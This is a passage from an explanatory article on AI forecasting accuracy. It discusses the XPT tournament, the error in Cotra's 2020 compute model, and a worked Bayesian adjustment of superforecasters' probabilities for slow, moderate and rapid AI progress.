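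In the XPT, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Readers therefore can't identify the more reliable long-term forecasters by who did best on the first 38 questions.

Long-term models can also fail because of one bad input. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, built an influential model in 2020 of when AI would transform the world. A retrospective quoted in the same LessWrong discussion found that the model was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates multiply efficiency by 3.7 and 243 respectively, a 65-fold error that the accurate inputs couldn't offset.

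Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with records of how each type of forecaster performs. These would soon provide more data, but questions about AGI will still take longer to show which forecasters are more accurate. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare that AGI existed by 2030, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. A declaration would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while the absence of one would favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1. By 2030, we may therefore have learned almost nothing about which group had the better view.

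### How far to adjust the published probabilities

The record justifies moving some probability from slow to faster progress, but not much. As a rough guide, if the four XPT results were independent, they were about 65 times as likely under the AI experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Counting all four as a single surprise reduces this ratio to its fourth root, about 2.8. The adjustment for a whole scenario should be smaller still, because scenarios also cover robots, creative work and other abilities that these benchmarks don't test.

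Suppose the record is twice as likely if progress will be rapid as if it will be slow, and 1.5 times as likely if it will be moderate. In Karger and colleagues' survey, superforecasters gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 45%, 42% and 13%. Multiplying these by 1, 1.5 and 2, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, gives 34%, 47% and 19%. The factors are a judgement, but much larger ones would be hard to defend with so few independent results.

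Even this adjustment may be too large. In September 2025, shortly before that survey began, the institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI, so some participants had probably raised their forecasts already. A shift of about 10 percentage points away from slow progress is therefore closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. The case for moving AGI dates is weaker because it also depends on benchmark progress carrying over to the abilities AI still lacks.

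Forecasts that predicted fast progress from the start need a different correction. AI Digest's participants were nearly right about benchmarks, so there is little reason to raise their forecasts further. For *AI 2027*, progress at 65% of the predicted pace means each stage takes about one and a half times as long as in the scenario. This correction applies only to the original dates, because the AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times and stretching the current dates by the same factor would correct for the same error again.
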